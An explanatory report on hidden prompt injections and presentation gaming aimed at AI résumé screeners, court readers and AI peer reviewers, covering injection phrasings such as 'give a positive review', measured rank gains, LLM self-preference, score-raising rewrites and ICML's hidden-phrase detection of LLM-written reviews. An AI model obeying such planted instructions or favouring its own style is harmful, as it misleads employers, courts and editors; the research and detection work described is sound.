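The detectors cannot show whether hidden content is true or whether the applicant knew it was there. Some people may have used a template that already contained hidden text, according to *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026), a Duke University article about the study. Others may have used hidden text to list skills they really have. That can still amount to gaming the software, but it could also correct a mistake if the software had overlooked a real skill.

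### Changes over time and between occupations

From late 2019 to the end of 2023, the cascade flagged between 0.6% and 0.8% of résumés in the tracking set in each half-year. The share rose to about 1.2% in 2024, then fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. If every half-year had the same number of résumés, about 8,700, then the cascade flagged about 105 in each half of 2024 and 58 in the second half of 2025, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. In the matching set, the share fell from about 1.5% in mid-2024 to 1.0% in late 2025.

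Zhang and colleagues suspect that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise, and that applicants then became more careful as employers learned about the tactic. The researchers had no data on what applicants knew. The mix of employers and job boards that supplied the résumés may also have changed.

The number of résumés with hidden text kept growing even as their share fell. Kingery reports a sevenfold increase between July 2024 and November 2025 and presents it as a sign that the tactic is spreading fast. But if the share fell by a third over the same period, the total number of résumés must have grown about tenfold. Employers have more hidden text to deal with because they have more résumés overall.

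The differences between groups are small. The table gives the share of résumés flagged in some of them.

| Group | Matching set | Tracking set |
|---|---|---|
| All résumés | 1.19% | 0.91% |
| Technology, information and media | 1.26% | 1.04% |
| Bachelor's degree | 1.07% | 0.95% |
| Master's degree | 1.26% | 1.14% |
| PhD | 0.56% | 0.57% |

Technology had far more cases than any other industry, mainly because so many of the applicants work in it. Entertainment and real estate had higher rates, but each had at most 13 cases, too few to rank them. The PhD figures are based on only 12 cases.

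Engineering and information technology had the most cases, but their rates were close to the average or slightly above it. Marketing and project management had higher rates in both sets. Media and communication and arts and design had the highest rates, though with few cases. Some of this may be measurement error, because people in these fields probably use more decorative layouts, and decorative text was one of the main causes of false alarms. Entry-level and executive applicants had above-average rates, and managers had the lowest. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to competition for first jobs and the high stakes of executive ones, but they did not test that explanation.

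### Why surveys give much higher figures

Fortune (2025) reported that 41% of US job seekers admit to using hidden text to get past AI filters. The figure comes from *An AI Trust Crisis* (2025), in which Greenhouse, a company that sells hiring software, announced the results of its survey of 1,200 US job seekers. Of those who had not hidden text, 52% said they were considering it.

The survey's 41% is a share of people, while Zhang and colleagues counted résumés. Someone who hid text once and sent 50 ordinary résumés would belong to the 41% but add only one flagged document. If every job seeker sent the same number of résumés, the 41% would have to have hidden text in about one of every 41 résumés they sent for the two figures to agree. That seems low for people who bothered to learn the trick, so counting people instead of résumés probably explains only part of the gap.

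Respondents may also have misunderstood the question. Greenhouse's announcement describes prompt injections as "hidden text designed to bypass AI filters" but does not give the wording of the survey question. Some people may have said yes because they had added visible keywords or had written a prompt asking a chatbot to improve their résumé. In the same survey, 74% of job seekers said they used AI at all, and it would be surprising if more than half that number had also hidden text from human readers.

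Missed cases might raise the true share of résumés to about 4%, which is still far below 41%. The difference in countries doesn't explain the gap either, since the rate for North America in the matching set was only 1.01%.

Employers' answers fit the lower figure more easily. In Greenhouse's survey, 22% of US hiring managers said they had caught applicants hiding prompts in résumés. At a rate of 1%, a manager who received 100 résumés would get one with hidden text on average and would often miss it. So a fifth of managers could easily have caught at least one case at that rate.

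A third figure, from the large staffing company ManpowerGroup, lies between the two. The company told The New York Times that it finds hidden text in about 100,000 résumés a year, or 10% of those it scans with AI, according to The Interview Guys' *41% of Job Seekers Are Hiding Secret Text in Their Resumes*, a post on a careers blog. The post doesn't explain what the company counts as hidden text. The figure would be higher if it included harmless leftovers from templates than if it covered only attempts at manipulation.

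The 1% figure is a better guide than the survey to how many résumés with hidden text an employer will receive, though the survey is better evidence of how applicants feel about the practice. Greenhouse found that job seekers tend to regard AI as "leveling the playing field" against employers who use it to filter them, which may make hiding text seem fair.

### What a hidden line can gain

Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the hidden text worked, because they did not want to interfere with real applications. People make all of hireEZ's final screening decisions, so a higher score from the software would not be enough to get someone hired.

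Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, tested the effect on invented applicants. They asked two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o-mini, to rank ten candidates for an IT support job that required five years of experience. In some pools, all ten candidates had five years, and in others, half had ten instead. The résumés otherwise followed the same template.

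The researchers added one sentence to a single résumé. The sentence either praised the candidate or ordered the model to prefer them, and neither version mentioned any new qualifications. The researchers ran each test 100 times with the résumés in random order. The table gives the average number of places the candidate rose.

| Model and added line | Ten equal candidates | Mixed pool: ten years' experience | Mixed pool: five years' experience |
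|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, praise | 4.2 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, order | 4.1 | 2.0 | 6.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini, praise | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, order | 2.4 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| Largest possible average gain | 4.5 | 2 | 7 |

The last row is calculated from the average starting ranks and isn't from the study. Those ranks are 5.5 in a pool of equals and, if the model sorts correctly by experience, 3 and 8 in a mixed pool. By this measure, DeepSeek's response was close to the maximum possible. With equal candidates, either line moved a résumé to first place or very near it.

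Baxi and colleagues understate the effect of an order on DeepSeek when they write that the added line can "occasionally" lift a weaker candidate above a stronger one. A candidate who starts at an average rank of 8 and rises 6.5 places ends up around 1.5, ahead of nearly everyone with twice the experience. Praise was less reliable and helped the less experienced candidates only 41% of the time, but when it did help, they rose by more than seven places on average. All these candidates met the job's minimum requirement, so the employer would have got someone acceptable, but not the person it was looking for.

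The gains shrank as more candidates added a line. When the ten candidates were evenly matched, the line had almost no effect on DeepSeek once about eight of them used it. GPT-4o-mini showed the same pattern when the line was an order, but praise barely affected it no matter how many candidates used it.

Part of the decline is arithmetic. Suppose a model always ranks résumés with the line above those without it and otherwise ranks at random. If k of the ten résumés have the line, their average rank is (k + 1)/2, and the average rank of the rest is (k + 11)/2.

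| Résumés with the line | Their average rank | Average rank of the others | Gain compared with a pool where nobody uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 7 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 3 | 8 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 4.5 | 9.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 5.5 | – | 0 |

However, the incentive to use the line does not shrink as more applicants adopt it. An applicant with k rivals who use the line can expect a rank of (k + 11)/2 without it and (k + 2)/2 with it, a difference of 4.5 places for any k. As in an arms race, late adopters join to avoid falling behind, and once all ten have joined, they are back where they started. People would therefore not stop just because the gain had vanished.

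DeepSeek's response faded faster than this arithmetic predicts, so the model may also give less weight to a line that most résumés share, which would weaken the incentive to add one. Baxi and colleagues compared each pool with one in which nobody used a line. They did not measure what honest applicants lose when others cheat, so how strong the incentive is for late adopters is still unknown.

Real applicants are nowhere near that stage. Hidden instructions appeared in one résumé out of 1,400, so someone who uses one will rarely compete against another person doing the same. The line helps most in this situation, provided that the employer's system passes it to a model that responds to it. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and current models may resist better. The experiment also did not test hidden skills, the tactic most people use, so how much they help is unknown.

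### A hidden instruction in a court filing

Applicants who hide text usually risk no more than a rejection, but the penalty in court can be more serious. In July 2026, a plaintiff without a lawyer filed documents in a Connecticut court with hidden instructions telling any AI to side with the plaintiff. 404 Media confirmed this by downloading the filings from the court's website (*Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing Telling AI to Side With Them*, 2026). QLS Proctor's *Self-rep sanctioned for hiding AI prompts in pleadings* (2026) identifies the case as Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group.

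The court does not use AI to review filings, and someone there noticed that the documents had more white space than the plaintiff's other filings. The plaintiff called the instructions an "audit" to find out whether the court was using AI, and told 404 Media that either the court used no AI and nobody would ever find the text, or an AI would find it. This overlooks attentive human readers, who made hidden text much less worth the risk in the earlier two-reader example.

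The instruction was also badly suited to auditing whether an AI had read the document, because a person who found the argument convincing could have ruled in the plaintiff's favour.

The judge, Walter Spader Jr., did not believe the explanation. Berman (2026), in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*, quotes his decision at length. The plaintiff had hidden more text after the court's warning, including on the morning of the hearing, and called the later messages jokes. Spader found that the instructions had not affected any ruling, but that the attempt itself was misconduct. He compared it to a secret message to the court that the other side cannot see or answer. The plaintiff may continue the case and use AI to write, but must now file everything on paper.

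When 404 Media gave the motion to ChatGPT and asked for a decision, it ruled against the plaintiff. Asked about the hidden text, ChatGPT said it had noticed the text and ignored it. This was a single informal test, and the model's account of its own reasoning may not be accurate, but the result suggests that hidden instructions can now count against the writer with an AI reader too. Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection* describes an earlier case in which the court's own AI flagged hidden text in a petition and the two lawyers responsible were fined about $16,000.

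### Visible wording that models prefer

Comparing the page with the extracted text exposes only hidden text. An applicant can avoid being caught this way by tailoring the visible wording instead, and the easiest way is to have an LLM write it. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested whether models that screen résumés favour text they wrote themselves.

The study used 2,245 résumés that people had written before LLMs were in wide use. Several models each wrote a new opening summary for every résumé, based on the rest of its text and within a set length range. Each model then compared its own summary with the original and chose which was stronger. Both summaries described the same person, so a preference could not reflect a difference in qualifications.

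Xu and colleagues measure bias as the probability that a model chooses its own summary minus the probability that it chooses the other one. After they adjusted for features such as length, tone and vocabulary, the bias of the five larger models ranged from 67% to 82%. GPT-4o had a bias of 82%, which means it would choose its own summary about 91% of the time. Smaller models had weaker biases, and the smallest had none.

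Statistical adjustments capture only part of what makes writing good, so the researchers also tested whether the models' summaries were simply better by asking 18 people to compare pairs of summaries without knowing who had written them. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA 3.3-70B tended to choose their own summaries even where people preferred the original. Each person judged only 30 pairs, so this is a rough check, but it suggests that the models' choices depend partly on something human readers don't value.

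It is less clear that LLMs favour their own writing in particular. When GPT-4o compared its summaries with DeepSeek-V3's, it preferred DeepSeek's. After adjustment, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries over the other two models' by only 12% to 15.5%, and LLaMA showed little preference either way. Much of the bias against human writing may therefore be a general preference for the style LLMs share. Xu and colleagues did not test this directly by having a model choose between a human's summary and another model's.

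An applicant who doesn't know which model an employer uses would have to guess if each model gave a large advantage only to its own writing, but can use any popular chatbot if the models rate the same kind of writing highly. And if people don't mind the polished version, using a chatbot is worthwhile however unlikely an AI reader is, because it doesn't hurt the applicant's chances with a person.

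To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. Each pool contained two versions of five candidates' résumés, one with a human-written summary and one with a summary written by the screening model. The model then chose four of the ten. Résumés with the model's own summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The gap was widest in business jobs such as sales and accounting, and narrowest in fields such as agriculture. The effect on actual hiring is probably smaller, because real pools don't contain two copies of each person and real differences in experience would make style matter less.

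The preference also appeared when the models only revised the human summary and kept its facts, though it was weaker for some models. Many people already use chatbots this way. The result still counts as gaming, but these applicants may only have wanted to fix their grammar. Telling the screening model to ignore whether a person or an AI wrote the text reduced LLaMA's bias from 79% to 30%, but GPT-4o's only from 82% to 61%.

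Applicants lose out if they write their own summaries, whether by choice or because they lack access to a good model. Employers can find hidden text by comparing two versions of a page, but that comparison won't reveal whether an applicant used a chatbot to please the screening software. A rule against doing so would have to distinguish these applicants from those who used a chatbot to write clearly, even though both may have submitted the same words.

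## Research papers tuned to AI reviewers

Like job applicants, researchers who submit a paper don't know whether an AI will read it. In peer review, a conference or journal sends the paper to a few other researchers, who recommend whether to accept it. Many reviewers now use LLMs, sometimes against the rules, and authors rarely find out which reviews came from one. In 2025, some authors turned out to have hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their manuscripts.

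### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (July 2025) reported such instructions in papers from 14 institutions in eight countries. The Japan Times puts the number of papers at 17, mostly in computer science, with the instructions in white text or extremely small type. All were on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review.

In *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, Lin (2026) found 18 manuscripts with hidden prompts by searching the site for phrases such as "give a positive review". The table sorts the manuscripts by what their prompts asked for.

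| Request to the AI reviewer | Manuscripts |
|---|---|
| Write a positive review, or mention no negatives | 10 |
| Recommend acceptance | 3 |
| Both of these | 2 |
| Follow an outline that lists strengths to praise and trivial flaws to mention | 3 |

Lin found no cases on four other preprint sites or among published papers. The true number is probably higher than 18, because an author can put the instruction in the copy sent to a conference and remove it before posting the paper publicly. Lin takes the identical wording of many instructions as a sign that authors copied them from one another. That is plausible, but a search for known phrases would tend to find similar wording anyway.

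Whether a hidden instruction works depends on the model and on the reviewer's prompt. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 898 conference papers with and without a hidden request for a positive review. The request raised most of the low scores given by the Gemini models, but few of those given by the GPT-5 family or Claude Haiku 4.5. In Lin's own test, hidden instructions had no effect when the user explicitly asked the model for criticism.

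### The "lazy reviewer" defence

One author planned to withdraw the manuscript after the hidden text was discovered, according to Lin. A professor at Waseda University in Tokyo instead defended the practice as a trap for "lazy reviewers" who use AI even though conferences ban it, iAfrica reported.

Hidden instructions to praise a paper would make a poor trap for reviewers who use LLMs, because they would leave very little evidence. If an LLM follows one and writes a glowing review, the author can't tell it from a review by a person who liked the paper, let alone prove the difference to the organisers. Lin suggests that a real trap would ask for something obviously wrong, such as a review of a different paper. That would reveal that the reviewer used an LLM without helping the author, and conference organisers can use the same method.

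None of the 18 manuscripts did this. Every instruction favoured the authors, and the three longest told the model to play down any weaknesses. An author whose trap worked would also have gained from the reviewer's misconduct. Some authors may have believed in the defence or copied the line without much thought, and Lin doesn't guess at their motives. He classes the instructions as a questionable research practice because the authors hid a request that served their own interests.

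### Rewriting the framing and leaving the evidence alone

Most conferences forbid hidden instructions and can reject a paper for containing one. Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, studied edits that break no rule. A *presentation-only revision* is a visible rewrite of a paper's framing that leaves its methods and results unchanged. Yang and colleagues collected over 500 unpublished papers on machine learning and related fields, and set different limits for three parts of each paper:

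- Their program could rewrite the abstract, introduction, related work, discussion and conclusion, but could not add claims that the original paper didn't support.
- It could rephrase the descriptions of methods and the analysis of results, but had to keep the facts.
- It could not touch the data, tables, figures, equations, proofs or numerical results.

The program first got three reviews of the original paper from an AI reviewer. It identified the recurring complaints, chose edits from a list of more than 20 strategies, rewrote the paper and got three new reviews. It kept the new version if these were more favourable overall, and otherwise returned to the best version so far. It repeated this for up to eight rounds, using the same model as editor and reviewer.

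| AI reviewer | Score before | Score after | Average gain | Papers that gained at least 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.80 | 5.27 | 1.47 | 87.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.18 | 5.42 | 1.24 | 79.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.12 | 6.03 | 0.91 | 58.4% |

Across the three models, the average gain was 1.21 points out of 10, and 75.1% of papers gained at least one point. A score of 5 means just below the standard for acceptance and 6 means just above it, so the average revised paper was still below the standard with both Claude models. For papers with concrete gaps in their experiments, such as tests on a single dataset, scores levelled off at about 5.0 to 5.5.

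Luck explains little of the gain. Keeping the best of several versions favours those that happened to get generous reviews, but when a model reviewed the same paper repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of only 0.10 to 0.28. So picking the highest-scoring of eight identical versions would add roughly 0.2 points at most.

Yang and colleagues also compared their method with simpler ones on a subset of the papers. The table gives the average gain in points.

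| Method | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One rewrite of the whole paper after one set of reviews | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Eight rounds, abstract only | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Eight rounds, whole paper, fixed set of edits | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Full method | 1.53 | 1.02 |

None of these methods only polishes the prose, so the evidence on polishing is less direct. Of all rounds, 30.8% produced a new best version, compared with 27.8% of those that included polishing. The rate was 49.3% for rounds that rewrote the related work to stress how the paper differs from earlier research, and 44.9% for rounds that expanded the discussion of the results. These figures suggest that polishing contributed little, but they don't isolate the effect of any one edit because a round could combine several.

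### Why praise was easier to win than criticism was to remove

A separate model compared the reviews from before and after each round. The praise became stronger in 86.1% of rounds, while the criticism became milder in 68.4% and harsher in the other 31.6%. Even among the rounds that raised the score, the criticism became harsher in 15.8%.

A likely reason is that an author can supply praise that the reviewer can repeat. When a revised paper called its result "the first" of its kind, the AI reviewer did too. A complaint about a missing experiment is harder to address, because only the experiment would fully answer it, and a paragraph defending the gap can draw attention to it.

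Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a paper whose score from Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 3 to 6 after revision. The first review objected that the paper used only two datasets. The revision described them as "complementary data regimes", and the next review listed the validation across "complementary data regimes" as a strength, though it still mentioned the narrow scope, in milder terms. The revision also acknowledged some limitations that the first review hadn't raised, and the second review's two new criticisms were about those limitations.

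Their claim that the revision resolved none of the six original complaints goes too far. One complaint was that the paper didn't analyse how much computation its method needs. The revision added that analysis to the discussion and the complaint disappeared, which seems fair. Another complaint was about a missing comparison, and the revision explained why the comparison was impractical. If the explanation is correct, a human reviewer might accept it too.

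### Rewording only the abstract

A much smaller edit can also change the score. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, reworded only the abstracts of 100 papers. They used 40 rejected submissions to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, 40 rejected submissions to Agents4Science, a conference for AI-written papers, and 20 papers from the journal *Nature Communications*. The abstract made up about 3.5% of the text in the conference papers.

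Li and colleagues tried three kinds of rewording: keeping the exact meaning, writing a new abstract from a summary of the paper, and presenting the contribution more boldly. In most runs, their program tried 20 versions per paper, four at a time, and built on whichever version an AI reviewer scored highest. They then compared eight reviews of the final version with eight of the original, and counted a success only if the rise in score was statistically significant at the 5% level.

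Li and colleagues got a statistically significant gain for about 38% of conference papers when they used the best of three kinds of rewording for each paper. Those papers gained an average of 1.31 points out of 10 from Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 from GPT 5.4 Mini. Three attempts at a 5% test would succeed by luck with at most 15% of papers, so most of the effect is real. Li and colleagues also report that over 60% of papers gained something, significant or not, but this means little because the best of three attempts could beat the original up to three-quarters of the time even if rewording did nothing.

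These gains leave out the papers for which rewording failed, which may be why they look as large as those in the study by Yang and colleagues. If those papers gained nothing, the average gain for all the conference papers was about 0.5 points with Gemini and 0.3 with GPT, close to the 0.46 and 0.27 points that Yang and colleagues got from the abstract alone with the two Claude models. Both studies therefore indicate that the abstract matters, and the second suggests that rewriting the rest of the framing matters more.

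Papers that the AI reviewer had clearly rejected were the easiest to improve. The success rate was above 50% for these papers and below 30% for borderline ones. Writing a new abstract also worked more often on papers written by people than on those written by AI. This fits the finding that models screening résumés prefer the style of LLMs, since an AI-written abstract may already have that style. The journal papers were harder to improve, with four successes out of 20 using Gemini and one out of 20 using GPT, which is no more than chance would produce. Journal papers are longer, so the abstract is a smaller part of what the model reads.

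Rewording an abstract took about five minutes and cost about $1. Spending 17 times as much on one paper where the method had worked poorly raised its score by about another point, so authors with more money may have an advantage.

### Revising without checking whether the score improved

*Review Arcade* tested a simpler approach on 984 papers submitted to a shared reviewing system for language-processing conferences. One model, Qwen3.6-35B, reviewed each paper and revised it in response, ten times in a row. The researchers limited the edits in different ways and had the model review the unedited papers again for comparison.

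| Edits allowed | Score fell | Score unchanged | Score rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 45% | 27% |
| Cosmetic only | 22% | 42% | 36% |
| Larger changes neither requested nor forbidden | 25% | 44% | 31% |
| Anything, including invented evidence | 28% | 36% | 36% |

The 36% overstates how much cosmetic edits helped, because 27% of papers got a higher score with no edits. Letting the model invent evidence didn't help more than cosmetic edits did. It rarely invented any, perhaps because of its safety training, and its changes to the methods may have introduced inconsistencies.

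These results are much weaker than those of Yang and colleagues, probably mainly because *Review Arcade* kept revisions whether or not they raised the score. Bad edits stayed in the paper, while Yang and colleagues' program would have discarded them. This can't be the whole explanation, since the fixed set of edits in that study's comparison also raised scores without that check. The studies also used different models, and *Review Arcade* mostly clarified and reorganised the text rather than repositioning the paper against earlier work.

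Studies disagree about how much a single rewrite helps. Joachim Baumann and colleagues found that asking an LLM once to improve a paper in response to AI reviews could raise its score substantially. *Review Arcade* used a prompt based on theirs, without the instructions that might lead to deeper changes, and found no significant effect after ten rounds. Yang and colleagues found a small gain from a single rewrite. An author can therefore expect little from asking a chatbot once to "fix" a paper, and more from testing many versions and keeping the best.

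Real authors also don't know which model a reviewer uses. On a subset of their papers, Yang and colleagues found an average gain of 1.42 points when the same model edited and reviewed, and 0.88 when the reviewer was a different model. The gain was only 0.13 when GPT-5-mini edited and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviewed. When Li and colleagues tested their abstracts on two larger models, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rewording still worked for some papers, but generally for fewer than with the original reviewer. Nobody appears to have published a similar test on models released since then.

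### Whether clearer framing counts as gaming

The main objection to calling any of this gaming is that a better-explained paper deserves a better score. Reviewers are supposed to judge the writing, and ICLR's review form includes a presentation score. Edits that only explain how a paper differs from earlier work are improvements, because they help human readers as well as AI ones.

Yang and colleagues argue that the AI reviewers mistook better writing for better science, though they accept that clarity can justify a higher score. In their example, the paper's contribution score rose although its results were the same. Li and colleagues found that scores for soundness and contribution rose more than scores for presentation. This suggests the same mistake but doesn't prove it, because a clear explanation can also help a reader recognise that a method is sound.

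Li and colleagues also argue that their abstracts weren't simply better written. They measured fluency by how well an older language model, GPT-2 XL, could predict the text, and found no improvement. But this doesn't measure how clearly an abstract explains its ideas. For the most successful kind of rewording, their prompt asked for more clarity, coherence and precision, so some of those abstracts may well have been better written.

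The best evidence that the edits went beyond clarity comes from Yang and colleagues' check of their own method. Three people compared the original and revised versions of 30 papers without knowing which was which, and rated how well each of five aspects matched, from 0 (a material difference) to 2 (no difference).

| Aspect of the paper | Average rating out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Experimental setup | 1.93 |
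| Method | 1.87 |
| Core contribution | 1.63 |
| Results and evidence | 1.60 |
| Conclusions and main claims | 0.97 |

Only 20 of the 30 papers kept their scientific content by the standard Yang and colleagues had set. The researchers still conclude that the content was unchanged, because the differences were mostly in the claims. This is too generous, since a paper's claims are part of its content. If a revision claims more on the same evidence, the higher score rewards overstatement, which is gaming. The 1.21-point gain probably reflects both clearer explanations and stronger claims, and the study can't separate them.

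### What human reviewers would make of the revisions

The best way to settle the question would be to have human experts score both versions without knowing which is which, but none of the three studies did this. Li and colleagues assume that people would judge the reworded papers as they judged the originals, and *Review Arcade* calls for a study with human reviewers. Such a study would have to be large because reviewers disagree so much. In the data for *Review Arcade*, the correlation between human reviewers' overall scores for the same paper was only 0.26.

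Indirect evidence is mixed on how human reviewers would respond to edits aimed at AI reviewers. In the *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* benchmark, human reviewers devoted a larger share of their criticism to unclear writing than nearly all of the models did. For seven of the 12 models, the gap was about 14 to 20 percentage points. Edits that make a paper clearer might therefore please people even more than they please an AI. But people also noticed the changed claims in the check by Yang and colleagues, and an expert in the field may object to a false claim to be first.

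This matters to an author who doesn't know who will review the paper. Suppose a revision raises an AI's score by 0.88 points, the average gain with an unfamiliar model, and lowers a person's score by 0.3. (The second number is invented, because nobody has measured it.) The author gains on average if p, the probability of an AI reader, is above

0.3 / (0.88 + 0.3) ≈ 0.25

If the revision lowers a person's score by only 0.2, the threshold falls to about 0.19. Li and colleagues cite an analysis by Pangram, which makes AI-detection software, that classed 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews as fully AI-generated. An author who used 21% as p would revise the paper in this second case but not in the first. If people were indifferent to the revision or liked it, almost any chance of an AI reader would justify a one-dollar edit.

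### A conference that told authors an AI would read

For the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) told authors that each paper in full review would get one clearly marked AI review, without a score or a recommendation, and that people would make all the decisions. It also told them that they needed no special steps beyond the usual formatting rules. Authors couldn't try the AI system before submitting, and the system had safeguards against hidden instructions.

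*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that used an OpenAI model to review 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under $1 each. At least two people also reviewed each paper. Authors therefore knew that both an AI and people would read their work, but not how much the AI's review would count.

The AI review seems to have had little influence. In a survey, 13.8% of the reviewers and senior committee members who responded said it had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, while 55.6% said it had not. Participation was voluntary, and the figures don't show whether the changes helped or hurt the authors. The AI gave no score, so an author could benefit only by influencing what it wrote and hoping that it persuaded someone. Some respondents still worried that authors would write for the AI at the expense of the science. Biswas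 and colleagues didn't compare the submissions with those of earlier years, so it is unknown whether authors did this.

Unlike the reviewers in the other studies, the system also checked each paper in several stages and could run code to test calculations. Biswas and colleagues inserted 783 errors into published papers, and the system caught 64% of them, compared with 43% for a single prompt to the model. It caught 76% of the errors in technical correctness, but only 45% of those concerning a paper's significance. Respondents also complained most often that the AI judged novelty and importance poorly. Reframing is meant to influence these judgements, so the system might be vulnerable to it, but nobody appears to have tested the system with revisions that change only a paper's presentation.

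Authors can also use AI reviews to find mistakes. Survey respondents rated the AI reviews well above the human ones for identifying technical errors. In January 2026, ICML, another large machine learning conference, gave authors AI feedback on about 4,500 papers before the submission deadline and did not show it to reviewers. An author who corrects a faulty proof after reading such feedback has improved the paper, even if they only wanted to satisfy an AI reviewer.

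## Conferences that test whether an AI wrote the review

At most conferences, authors who want only human reviewers have to trust reviewers to follow the rules. For its 2026 conference, ICML let authors choose how much AI use to accept from reviewers, then tested whether the reviewers complied.

### A choice between two policies

ICML had two policies on LLMs in reviewing. Policy A banned them at every stage, apart from incidental use in tools such as web search and spelling checkers. Policy B let reviewers use an LLM to understand a paper, find related work and polish a review they had written. They could not ask it for the paper's strengths and weaknesses, questions for the authors or a draft of the review.

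Authors could require Policy A or allow Policy B. Papers that required A went only to reviewers who had to follow A, while papers that allowed B could get reviewers of both kinds. Authors and reviewers could not see each other's policies. For each paper, the authors also had to nominate one of themselves as a *reciprocal reviewer*, who reviews other people's papers in return. Anyone whose paper required A had to be willing to review under A.

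Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025) write in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* that a single rule would have alienated much of the field. In their survey of 74 past reviewers, about 40% strongly preferred to review under a ban on LLMs, and about 30% strongly preferred to use them. About half said that, as authors, they would require Policy A, the ban. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that authors required it for only 29.4% of the 23,918 papers in the main track.

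If every reviewer obeys the rules, a person judges every paper under both policies, so p, the author's estimate of the chance of an AI reader, should be zero. But Policy B still gives authors a reason to think about LLMs, because a reviewer may ask one to explain a paper, and the explanation may repeat the authors' claim that their method is the first of its kind. Policy A removes that reason if reviewers follow it.

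Authors who trust Policy A may lose out if reviewers violate it. In the earlier example, rewriting a paper's framing raised an AI's score by 0.88 points and lowered a person's by 0.3. If AI writes 10% of the reviews despite the policy, the rewrite would lower the average score by 0.18 points, so an author who trusted the policy and left the paper alone made the better choice. If AI writes 40% of them, the rewrite would raise the average by 0.17. In this example, authors are therefore better off leaving the framing alone only while violations stay below the earlier threshold of about 25%.

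### Two phrases drawn at random

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, describes how ICML looked for violations. The organisers compiled a list of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. They then hid a request in the paper's file for any LLM to include both phrases in its review. Unlike the hidden instructions that some authors had used, the request did nothing to help the paper. Software searched the finished reviews for the phrases, and a person read every flagged review in case the reviewer had noticed the request and mentioned it.

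The method comes from *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025). Ordinary AI detectors look at style, so they can repeatedly and wrongly accuse someone who happens to write like an LLM. Rao and colleagues avoid this by choosing the phrases at random, without regard to the reviewer, so a reviewer's writing style cannot make a match more likely with one draw than another.

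A list of 170,000 phrases contains about 14.4 billion possible pairs. Suppose that a person's review happens to include m phrases from the list. It then includes m(m − 1)/2 pairs, and the chance that the drawn pair is one of them is

(m(m − 1)/2) / 14.4 billion

With eight listed phrases, a review contains 28 pairs, and the chance of a false match is about one in 500 million.

Reviewers submitted about 53,000 reviews under Policy A, so even a small chance of error in each could add up. Rao and colleagues therefore control the *family-wise error rate*, the probability of wrongly flagging even one review among all those tested. This is at most the sum of each review's chance of being wrongly flagged. If each of the 53,000 reviews contained eight listed phrases, the sum would be about one in 10,000, the same rate Agarwal and colleagues state. By comparison, a detector with a 1% false positive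 rate would wrongly flag about 530 reviews if people had written all 53,000.

The error rate covers only matches that arise by chance. A genuine match is strong evidence that a reviewer gave the paper to an LLM and used some of the LLM's output, but it doesn't show how much of the review the LLM wrote or whether the LLM influenced the verdict. ICML did not need to know this to enforce Policy A, which banned all such use. Agarwal and colleagues say they were not judging the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions.

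### What the check caught

The check found 795 reviews, by 506 reviewers, that broke Policy A. ICML deleted these reviews. It also removed 51 reviewers who had used an LLM in more than half of their reviews, and deleted the rest of their reviews.

Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were reciprocal reviewers for papers still under consideration. ICML rejected the 497 papers that depended on them, about 2% of all submissions. This also penalized co-authors who may have known nothing about the violation. Other authors had to wait for new reviewers because ICML had deleted reviews of their papers.

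The 795 reviews are a minimum. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the concealed request more than 80% of the time, but none was fully reliable. The check also depends on an LLM's words appearing in the review, so it would miss a reviewer who broke Policy A only by asking an LLM to explain a proof.

For the same reason, the count can't be used to estimate total AI use. The flagged reviews were 1.5% of those written under Policy A. Dividing by 0.8 to allow for models that ignored the request would give 1.9%, but that figure still covers only the kind of use the check was designed to catch. Estimating the total would also require knowing how often reviewers used LLMs in other ways, which the check didn't measure.

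### How many reviewers kept to Policy A

Kim and colleagues published better evidence in September 2026. They surveyed reviewers anonymously after the review process ended and ran a sample of reviews through Pangram's AI-detection software. They also randomly assigned a policy to some of the reviewers who had no preference.

| Measure | Policy A reviewers | Policy B reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews flagged by the phrase check | 1.5% | 2.9% |
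| Surveyed reviewers who said they had used an LLM | 22.5% | 91.5% |
| Surveyed reviewers who reported a use their policy banned | 22.5% | 36.5% |
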